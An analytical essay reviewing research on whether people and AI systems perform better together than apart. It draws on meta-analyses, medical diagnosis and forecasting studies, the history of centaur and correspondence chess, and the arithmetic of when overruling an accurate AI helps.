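People designed *AutoAnalysis*, and AI agents did most of the reading. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their criteria and methods in advance, searched two databases and added the studies behind twelve earlier reviews, which gave them 1,759 records. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper the pipeline accepted, until it had 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra looked for the full papers, accepted 420, and extracted the scores, sample sizes and details of each experiment. The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the averages change as new papers come out.

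As a sanity check, the researchers rechecked 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full-text review and extraction. A separate agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1 so that it came from a different model family, audited a separate random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The screening disagreements were over borderline cases, and the full-text disagreements arose because the agent couldn't open the papers. In the extraction sample, it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

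That is reassuring, but samples of 30 are small. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. If the auditor would dispute a tenth of all screening decisions, that would be about 1,500 records, compared with the 2,403 that passed. Scattered mistakes of this kind would probably not overturn the main result, which matches a review that people did by hand, but they could more easily distort comparisons between small subgroups.

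### Dividing the work

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In *AutoAnalysis*, this division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). In the 2024 meta-analysis, experiments that divided tasks this way had also shown an average gain (0.22), but there were only three of them, with four effect sizes, and the gain could easily have been chance.

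Dividing the work might help when the person and the AI are better at different parts of it. Suppose a task has two parts, both must be right, and success on one is independent of success on the other. The person gets the first part right 90% of the time and the second 60%, so she completes 54% of tasks correctly. The AI gets 70% and 95%, and completes about 67%, which makes it the more capable partner overall. But if she does the first part and the AI does the second, they complete about 86%. She also never has to decide whether to overrule the AI, which is the step where people in the usual experiment lose accuracy.

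Vaccaro and colleagues note that in most of the decision tasks they reviewed, the person and the AI each made the whole decision instead of dividing the work, and the person then had the last word. They think results might have improved if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Correcting for even two would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the synergy result misses. Tasks that divide neatly may also differ in other ways from those that don't. An experimenter who assigns sub-tasks sensibly must already know who is good at what, and that knowledge could explain much of the result. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

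The same caution applies to other features. Experiments in which the AI explained its answers showed more augmentation in 2026, though explanations made no significant difference in 2024. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants.

### What the averages leave open

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured the AI alone. The other 397 can show that people improve with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. The 54 may also be unusual, because researchers can score an AI alone only on a task it can finish alone, and much ordinary work cannot start until someone explains what is wanted. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the earlier review, which left out tasks that the person, the AI or both could not do alone.

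The test for synergy is also slightly too strict. Researchers compare the pair with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment. When the two partners are close, the higher scorer was often a little lucky, which makes the pair look worse than it is. This can't explain a shortfall of 0.54 where the AI was clearly ahead, but it may explain some of the smaller losses.

Results also vary widely. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 92% for both outcomes in both reviews. A hospital or a software company can therefore learn very little about its own case from an average of −0.35, because its true figure might be well above zero or far below −0.35.

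In many experiments, people make short, separate judgments, sometimes on as few as 15 images. The results reveal little about projects that last for weeks, or about whether people gain or lose skills over time. Open-ended tasks are also difficult to score reliably. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) points out that the fluency of AI-assisted writing can sway expert raters. If so, some of the apparent gains in writing tasks come from more polished prose rather than better content.

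Finally, the models in these studies are behind today's, because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes months or years. Newer models should make augmentation easier, since people will have better answers to copy, but should make synergy harder on tasks where the person has little evidence of her own. These predictions extrapolate from the split by relative ability and the theory of overlapping evidence, and averaging older studies can't confirm them.

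### How far ahead the AI can be

In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the AI system MAI-DxO scored 83% on very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, and 80% on emergency cases, compared with 47%. These gaps are much wider than in most collaboration experiments. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the study when *Science* published it. The hard cases unfolded in steps, so the AI or the physician had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. According to Park, MAI-DxO works as a panel of AI doctors that propose and debate diagnoses and weigh each test's expected value against its cost. Microsoft says diagnosis with it costs between a third and a half of what existing systems would spend.

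The study reports no scores for physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it measures the gap between the two but not what they could do together.

The gap does show how hard the physician's job would be. If, for illustration, the physician's and the AI's errors were independent, only the AI would be right on 53% of the hard cases and only the physician on 6%, a ratio of about nine to one. A physician who overruled the AI whenever she disagreed would therefore do a lot of harm. If she could recognise perfectly when she was right and the AI was wrong, the pair would reach 89% accuracy. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one, and choosing perfectly would raise accuracy from 80% to 89%. In both settings the physician's knowledge could help, but only if she knew when to use it. Microsoft has since begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that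 will use the system with real patients, where this question arises.

In forecasting, by contrast, the best people and the best AI systems are now almost level. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between the best bots and the best humans. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

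On a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the two teams is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 49.9%. Some individual professionals still stand out. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

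Metaculus did not test people and bots together either. *FutureEval spring results* describes how the organisers kept the two sides apart in the previous round. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots submitted theirs in the last hour and a half, and neither side could see the other's. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, mostly by taking the median, and reported no results for a mixed team. It also did not report whether the professionals consulted AI models, so the human forecasts may already have drawn on AI.

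The scoring rule allows a prediction about what a mixed team could do. With a logarithmic score, when two probabilities differ, their average always scores better than the midpoint of their two scores. If the professionals gave 60% to what happened and the bots gave 80%, averaging to 70% would score about one point above the midpoint. With the teams only 0.26 points apart, quite modest disagreements would put the average ahead of both. When the bots trailed by 20 points, the midpoint was ten points below the professionals, and averaging would almost certainly have made the professionals' forecasts worse. Likewise, if AI forecasters pull far ahead of people, simple averaging would make the AI's forecasts worse, and people would have to contribute more selectively.

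The bots did worse as a team when weaker forecasters joined on equal terms. In the summer contest, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also points to near-equality, in this case between AI systems and people with an exceptional forecasting record. But those people last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the result relies on a statistical extrapolation. This comparison, too, leaves out teams of people and AI.

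### Trials that test the combination

Trials with all three arms are the most informative, and one of the clearest comes from medicine. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025) tested AMIE, a language model optimised for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty clinicians listed possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases, with two clinicians reading each case. The researchers randomly assigned one to use search engines and standard medical resources, and the other to use AMIE as well.

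Clinicians working without assistance listed the correct diagnosis among their top ten in about a third of cases. With search and standard resources they did so in 44.4% of cases, and with AMIE in 51.7%. AMIE alone did so in 59.1%. AMIE helped clinicians more than search did, but their score with it was only about halfway between the search group's and AMIE's own.

This is augmentation without synergy again, in skilled professionals rather than crowdworkers. It is better evidence about a more capable system than either meta-analysis, because the gap, the task and the participants are all known. But the test used written case reports, and a clinician who reads the same text as the AI can't notice how a patient looks or moves. This removes much of the private evidence that might make her useful. The result is therefore better evidence of how well clinicians used AMIE's suggestions than of what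 they could add at a bedside.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* reports a pilot that scored AI-assisted forecasters against a real-money prediction market. The market is a demanding standard, and real events settle the questions, so a well-written answer has no advantage. The forecasters' own knowledge and skills predicted how well they did with AI, while the model's benchmark scores did not. If this result holds up, a person's ability still matters when the AI is strong. But some groups in the pilot were very small, and its author presents it as a source of hypotheses for a larger trial.

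*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd, the tendency of many people's errors to cancel out when their answers are averaged. People who all consult the same system are likely to make the same mistakes. A trial that scores each person separately would show the individual improvement but not the harm to the group's combined answer.

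The same paper describes a business that used AI support to forecast demand. Its forecasts improved and it wasted less stock, but its total sales fell. A shop that always orders exactly what it expects to sell will throw little away but run out more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the owner minds running out, which the forecasting score did not measure.

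## How the human role shrank in computer-assisted chess

Chess offers a much longer record than these experiments. Players have worked with programs better than themselves for almost thirty years, while the programs have kept improving. People seem to have helped in the early years, but by 2017 their contribution was hard to detect in the results.

### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the idea that followed, that a person and a machine playing as partners could reach a higher level than anyone had seen before. He tried it in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a computer with chess software, and Kasparov named the format *advanced chess*.

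A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in quick games without computers. With computers, in León, they drew 3–3, and The Independent reported that Kasparov then won a play-off without computers. Perhaps a player who can check every move for blunders loses less often to a better opponent. But Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later, so the software did not make everyone equal. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1998) called the León match "utterly futile" and thought the play-off contained its only decent chess.

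*Freestyle chess* dropped almost all restrictions. A team could use any number of people, computers and chess programs, which players call *engines*. A team that mixed people and engines became known as a *centaur*. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight online freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS events.

Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle chess tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a lead of d points implies an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A grandmaster rated 2500 should therefore score about 99% against either amateur without computers. According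 to a post in the forum thread *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, every team running an engine without strong human help was eliminated early, including two that used the chess supercomputer Hydra.

The story became famous as evidence that skill with computers matters more than skill at chess. But one knockout tournament is weak evidence, and a team driven by Hydra won the second event. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence, following 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a player's own rating made almost no difference, while past centaur results one standard deviation better raised the chance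 of winning by 7.6 percentage points.

So some people were reliably better partners for an engine than others. The results don't show whether any of them played better than an engine alone, because the study's centaurs played against other centaurs.

### Scoring the moves

Another approach is to score the moves themselves. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, did this with Stockfish 4, an engine that came out five years after the last PAL/CSS event. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had Stockfish search each position to a fixed depth and compared its preferred move with the one played. He used three measures of quality:

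- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice
- the average error, meaning how much value a move lost by Stockfish's reckoning
- the same error scaled to the state of the game, since players make bigger errors when one side is well ahead

He then ranked 850 freestyle performances alongside 849 by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching moves. On the two error measures they took slightly fewer than half, mainly because of one set of engine matches played at a slow pace.

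In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) calculated ratings from the quality of moves in the finals of three PAL/CSS events and in comparable games between engines.

| Games | Rating, all moves (about 95% range) | Rating, first 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
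| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams' lead of 121 points implies an expected score of about 67%. But the engines' games ran much longer than the teams' games, and the late moves lowered the engines' rating. On the first 60 moves alone, the lead is 56 points, which implies an expected score of about 58%. By 2013, engines playing alone were close enough to the old freestyle finalists that the difference could be chance, and Regan and colleagues conclude that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today".

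The method counts a move better than Stockfish's own choice as an error. Regan's analysis also rarely took more than 20 seconds a move, far less than the players had. He compares the analysis to a net that lets most particles through but still shows which body of water holds more of them. That works for ordinary accuracy, but the method could miss an occasional very deep plan, which is what many centaur players thought they were adding.

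Style also affects how often a player's moves match Stockfish's. Regan and colleagues found that people steer games towards forcing positions, in which only one move is good, even when engines advise them. Any strong player matches Stockfish more often in such positions, which may explain why the teams led clearly on matching moves but not on average error. The ratings account for this effect because their model predicts how a player of a given strength would do in the specific positions played.

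Neither study separates the effect of the person from the effect of the hardware. In the 2007–08 comparison, each engine ran on one processor core of an ordinary PC, while freestyle teams could use several machines. However, the engines had more time per game, which favored them.

### What people did for their engines

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed a more direct comparison, because its 30 entrants could choose each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. If the two sides were equally strong, wins would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

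The centaurs' advantage came mostly from the opening. With White, who moves first, they scored 65% against engines, while engines with White scored 56% against them. Across both colours, the centaurs averaged about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 rating points. Arno Nickel, who directed the tournament, concluded that this advantage almost disappeared when a centaur gained no edge from the opening. The humans contributed by finding openings that led to positions the opposing engine handled badly, and they did much of this work before the game.

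People also chose between engines during the game. Many entrants ran Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo side by side and had to decide which to follow when the engines recommended different moves. Software can now do this too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a program that combines up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero, each with a different strategy, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

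A third job was directing the search. In one of Nickel's examples, Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated the move as a draw. He trusted them, and the game went into an even ending. In later tests on one computer, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first and Stockfish took three. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning rook sacrifice in half a minute. An engine has to spread its time over a huge number of possible lines, so a person who picks the right one to examine saves a lot of searching, though this helps less when the engine is faster.

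Human involvement also had disadvantages. Centaurs lost time operating their software and sometimes entered the wrong move, while an engine playing automatically could keep analyzing while its opponent was thinking.

Better hardware may account for some of the centaurs' lead. Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful machines, played 30 games against centaurs, and each side won four. The centaurs won 20 games and lost nine against all the other engines. Either Cryptic was a better engine or the centaurs had benefited from bigger computers than most of their opponents had. Anson Williams and his team won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

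Three years later even that small lead had gone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by Ozymandias, one of the entrants, gives scores after 20 rounds of a similar tournament. The best two entries playing as engines had 11.5 points and the best centaurs had 11. Earlier in the event he put the draw rate at 89%, and he warned that the labels for who was playing as a centaur might be unreliable. One opponent of the leading engine, Zor, followed an opening line that had lost four rounds earlier. A person could have removed the line from the opening file between rounds, so even entries without a person at the board depended on someone's preparation.

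### Planning beyond the engine's horizon

Correspondence chess gives a person the best chance to contribute. Players have days for each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines. Edwards (2023) wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* after winning the 32nd world championship.

Jon Edwards had won earlier games by looking past the engines' *horizon*, the point at which their search stops. In one game, a published opening guide recommended castling, and engines of the time rated the resulting position highly because White was a pawn ahead. But Black could avoid losing by setting up a blockade. Edwards moved his rook instead and reached a different ending, which he won. The engines could not search far enough to detect the difference.

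Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world final shows how long such a plan can take. The pawns had locked together, leaving few ways to make progress. Edwards wanted to force Black's pawn on b6 to advance three squares, to b3, so that he could line up his rooks on the other side of the board and break through. Black didn't want to move it, so Edwards kept regrouping his pieces to create threats until advancing the pawn became the least bad reply. After Black's 33rd move, 37 moves passed without a capture or a pawn move before Black pushed the pawn one square, to b5.

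Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but only by taking more than 50 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. He had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

Plausibly, no engine of the time would have found this plan, because the reward lay so far ahead. The draw doesn't establish whether the plan was winning. Neither does his title, since he won only two games in the final, one of them because of an opponent's clerical error.

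Edwards says that engines using neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from data, changed the game within about two years. He ran his old games through them and found serious errors in almost all. He thinks the main hope left for people may be slow manoeuvring in fixed positions, as in the Osipov game.

The draw rates support his account of where correspondence chess has ended up, but not his timing. CCLA, an American correspondence league, lists results for the first 32 world finals:

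| World final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |

Most of the rise in the draw rate happened before neural-network engines were available. The apparent fall in the 32nd final is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At least 116 of the 120 games (97%) between the other players were draws.

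Since then, wins have become even rarer. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) covers the 34th world final, which began in December 2024. By late August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws. A few of the remaining games may still be won, since players can agree to a draw early but usually have to play out a win.

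### Whether people still add anything

These figures don't settle whether correspondence players now just pass on their engines' moves, though sceptics treat them as proof that they do. The figures would look the same if people still helped and play was already nearly perfect. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person who prevents one engine mistake in a hundred games will almost never win as a result.

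*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used simulations to look for unused human potential. It paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. A "manager" chose between their moves whenever the two disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored up to 50% with a strong engine as manager, and reached 54% with a network trained only to recognise which partner to trust. It reached 80% with an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game after each move.

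The researchers then made Leela stronger and kept Maia the same. In the two most unequal teams, neither realistic manager beat Leela alone, though the oracle still did so comfortably. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner could still contribute a few very valuable moves, but that these were hard to pick out. The oracle's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the oracle knew exactly how the opponent would reply, and anyone with that knowledge would benefit from a second option even if a poor player suggested it. The experiments also had no human participants.

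The decisive test would match a person using an engine against the same engine alone, on equal hardware and with the same opening preparation. None of the tournaments above did this, and no one appears to have published such a match with current engines. The closest early result is probably Nickel's 2005 correspondence match against Hydra, then the strongest chess computer, in which he won two games and drew one. But that was a different kind of contest, and engines were much weaker then.

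The test would also need many games. If 98% were draws and the person's side won all the rest, it would take about 300 games to produce six wins, the fewest that would be statistically significant by the usual standard. If that side won only twice as often as it lost, with the same share of draws, the test would need around 3,500 games.

Starting from unbalanced positions would produce more wins and make the test much shorter. Engine tournaments already do this, and Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mentions a correspondence event with similar openings. Another approach is to score draws differently. In a tournament Nickel describes, which began in November 2025, a player who draws with more material left gets three points and the opponent gets one. Both changes could reveal smaller differences in skill, but every player in both events is a human using an engine, so neither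 event isolates what the human adds.

Until someone runs the test, the record supports at most the claim that people may still help a little with preparation and very long plans. There is no good evidence that they improve a current engine's choice of individual moves.

### From chess to other work

Edwards calls correspondence chess the "canary in the coal mine" and expects the professions of accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under stress within a decade. Applying the lessons of chess to other work is extrapolation, and there are reasons to think chess is too pessimistic a guide and reasons to think it is too optimistic.

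People seem best placed to contribute evidence that the system lacks and knowledge of what the client wants, but chess needs neither because both partners see the whole board and the aim is fixed. The work is mostly calculation and judgement about a position that the engine can also examine. Krakowski and colleagues make a similar point about business, where decisions involve more uncertainty than in a game with defined rules. People could therefore stay useful in medicine or management long after engines had made them unnecessary in chess.

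Chess also helped the human partner in other ways. The rules never changed, each game had a clear result, and a player with an idea could test it on an engine within minutes. Someone planning a company's strategy may wait years to learn whether overruling the AI was a mistake, and even then may not be sure. The draw also protects a weaker partner, because anyone who copies a good engine can now draw against almost any opponent in correspondence chess. A business has no equivalent of a draw, so a firm whose staff slow down or wrongly overrule a better system could keep falling further behind.

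The order in which software took over human tasks in human-computer chess teams may apply to other fields better than the final result does. Software took over the choice between engines once programmers could train it on the outcomes of games. People kept long-range planning longer, perhaps because its results take so long to appear. By analogy, people in other fields would first lose the tasks that a computer can score quickly and easily, and would keep those where someone has to decide what counts as success.

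The pace of change in chess is the part of its history least likely to apply to other fields. About twenty years passed between Deep Blue's victory and a tournament in which human-computer teams had no visible advantage. But in forecasting, professionals lost almost all of their lead over the best bots in a single year.

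## Knowing when to rely on the system

In centaur chess, players' past results with engines predicted success better than their chess ratings did, so working with a stronger system seems to be a separate skill. Part of that skill is deciding which of the system's answers to accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*.

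On this definition, a person who accepts every answer from a very accurate system scores well without relying on it appropriately, because she isn't telling right answers from wrong ones. To score higher, she has to reject wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

### What it takes to overrule a good system

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person working alone would answer 80 correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

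| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person agrees with the AI | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Person disagrees with the AI | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Only the 26 disagreements matter, because in the other 74 cases the answer is the same whoever decides. The pair gains a point when she overrules the system's wrong answer and loses one when she overrules a right answer, so she helps only if she is right more than half the times she overrules. But she is right in eight of the 26 disagreements, or 31%. The pair scores 80 if she always overrules the system and 90 if she never does. It would score 98 if she could overrule the system in only the eight cases where she is right.

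Being good at the task is not enough for this. She also needs some sign of which disagreements she is likely to win. In general, if she rejects a share h of the AI's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, she improves on an AI of accuracy a only when

(1 − a) × h > a × f

When an AI is 90% accurate, a person who overrides it improves accuracy only if the share of its errors they catch is more than nine times the share of its correct answers they reject. Someone who catches half of the AI's errors must therefore reject fewer than one in eighteen of its correct answers.

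Researchers often measure reliance only when a person and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people switch to the AI's answer after first choosing another, separately for right and wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes: people can keep or abandon a right answer of their own, and adopt or refuse a right answer from the AI.

In practice people often fall well short of the break-even point. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected its advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. But to improve on the AI, they needed to reject wrong advice at three times the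 rate they rejected right advice, and they rejected it at only 1.4 times that rate.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Some people are much better than others at knowing when to rely on the system. The best evidence comes from ChatBench, the set of exam questions that Kong and colleagues used to estimate how much people's knowledge overlaps with a model's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

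People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The gap between the two models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about six when people used them.

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but a gain over people alone is augmentation. Llama was weaker than the average participant, so its 16-point gain is probably synergy as well. The case is less clear for GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann find that people using it did better than it did alone, while Kong and colleagues found, in the same dataset, that it did slightly better alone. They may disagree because ChatBench scores the models under more than one way of asking the questions.

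To separate people's skills, the study uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts ability and difficulty on one scale:

- alone: log-odds of a right answer = θ − β
- with an AI: log-odds of a right answer = κ − (β + γ)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so zero means an even chance. θ is a person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability when working with an AI, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is the change in that difficulty when an AI is available.

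Ability alone (θ) and ability with an AI (κ) rank people in different orders, so working with an AI takes some separate skill. A model that gave each person two abilities predicted unseen answers much better than a model that gave them one, and the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34. Three questions measure ability alone very roughly, though, and the correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six. The higher figure is safer to use, and even then at least 38% of the variation in ability with an AI is unrelated to how well people do by themselves.

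The spread in performance between people also narrowed by 59% when they had an AI, because weaker participants improved the most. Stronger ones had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

### Inferring what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann looked for the source of the second ability in the messages people typed. The language model GPT-4.1 rated each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of *theory of mind*, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows, believes or intends. People scored high when they supplied context that the AI lacked, asked it to confirm a step or challenged a likely mistake. They scored low when they left out the question they wanted answered, or asked about things where a person clearly has the advantage, such as whether it is bad to pee in a pool.

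These ratings predicted how well people did with an AI but did not reliably predict how well they did alone. When a person's messages on a question scored higher than that person's average, the AI's replies were also better. People's ability when working alone did not predict the quality of the replies.

The statistics are less decisive than that summary implies. The estimated link with solo performance was 0.40 on the log-odds scale (range −0.16 to 0.99), so there may well be a real link. The additional link when people had an AI was 0.65 (0.02 to 1.26), which only just excludes zero. A narrower rating, which ignored politeness and counted only reasoning about knowledge and beliefs, gave a clearer result (1.53, from 0.48 to 2.57). But the study is observational, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified message may get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking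 about what the AI knew.

### Questions the AI could not solve alone

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether people gain from an AI simply by copying it. They separated the questions each model could solve alone from those it could not, and found that people improved on both. On questions the AI could solve, the average gain was 1.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a person's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 80%. On those it could not solve, the gain was 0.80, enough to raise that chance from 50% to 69%. The people who gained most on one set also tended to gain most on the other.

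That evidence that conversation produces something neither partner had is weaker than it looks, because the study counts a question as unsolvable if the model got it right no more than half the time. A model that is right on 40% of attempts can still give many people the correct answer, so some of the gain could be copying. In a stricter test, which looked at questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 percentage points, with a range from 0.9 to 8.1.

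Another analysis measures sorting directly. Some participants gave a provisional answer before they opened the chat, which produced 1,395 cases where either the person or the AI was right but not both. Their score is the share of right provisional answers that they kept plus the share of right AI answers that they adopted. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 1 on average, and always choosing the right one would score 2. The participants scored 1.47, about halfway between the two.

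Both models date from 2024, and neither is a good stand-in for a much more capable system. Llama did worse than the average participant. GPT-4o did about 15 points better, so some participants probably matched or beat it. By comparison, in results Microsoft published in October 2026, MAI-DxO beat generalist physicians with reference materials by 47 points on very hard cases (83% to 36%). Skill at working with the AI mattered more on questions that the AI tended to get right, so this skill seems to consist largely of getting good answers from the system and accepting them, and only partly of correcting bad ones.

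### Advice without conversation

Riedl and Weidmann applied similar methods to an older experiment and got very different results. In that experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. An AI showed them its answer and its confidence, and in most conditions an explanation, but they could not ask it questions. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

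The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give a person working with the AI a fair chance of outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. The pair did so on all three tasks. The last two columns, from Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, show where the improvement came from.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change from people alone where the AI was right | Change where it was wrong |
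|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

People with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 items the AI got wrong across the three tasks. They still did better overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. However, they gained only 21% to 38% of what they could have gained by taking the AI's answer whenever it was correct and ignoring it otherwise. There were only 20 logic questions, so the result for that task may not extend to other logic questions.

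These studies don't establish that conversation protects people from an AI's errors while one-way advice does not, though Riedl and Weidmann lean towards that conclusion. Bansal's participants saw a wrong answer on each of those 23 items, while people chatting about an "unsolvable" question often had a fair chance of seeing a right one. The studies also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. An experiment that gave people the same wrong answers with and without a chat would settle the question.

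### Explanations and feedback

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even though a bad explanation might be expected to expose a wrong answer. The benefit of accepting more right answers roughly cancelled the harm of accepting more wrong ones, and explanations did no better than showing the AI's confidence alone.

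Mishra and colleagues found something similar with a more elaborate display. Their AI assessed each car from its photographs and, separately, from its specifications, then combined the two. Some participants could see both assessments. Seeing that the two agreed made people follow the advice more often, although the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement had no effect. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow an AI that was usually right, not by helping them find its mistakes.

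Perhaps people can learn what an explanation is worth only if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) by returning to the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten of the studies told participants the correct answer as they went along. The typical experiment had one session, 30 questions and no practice, which gave people little chance to learn anything about the AI.

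| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy, g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

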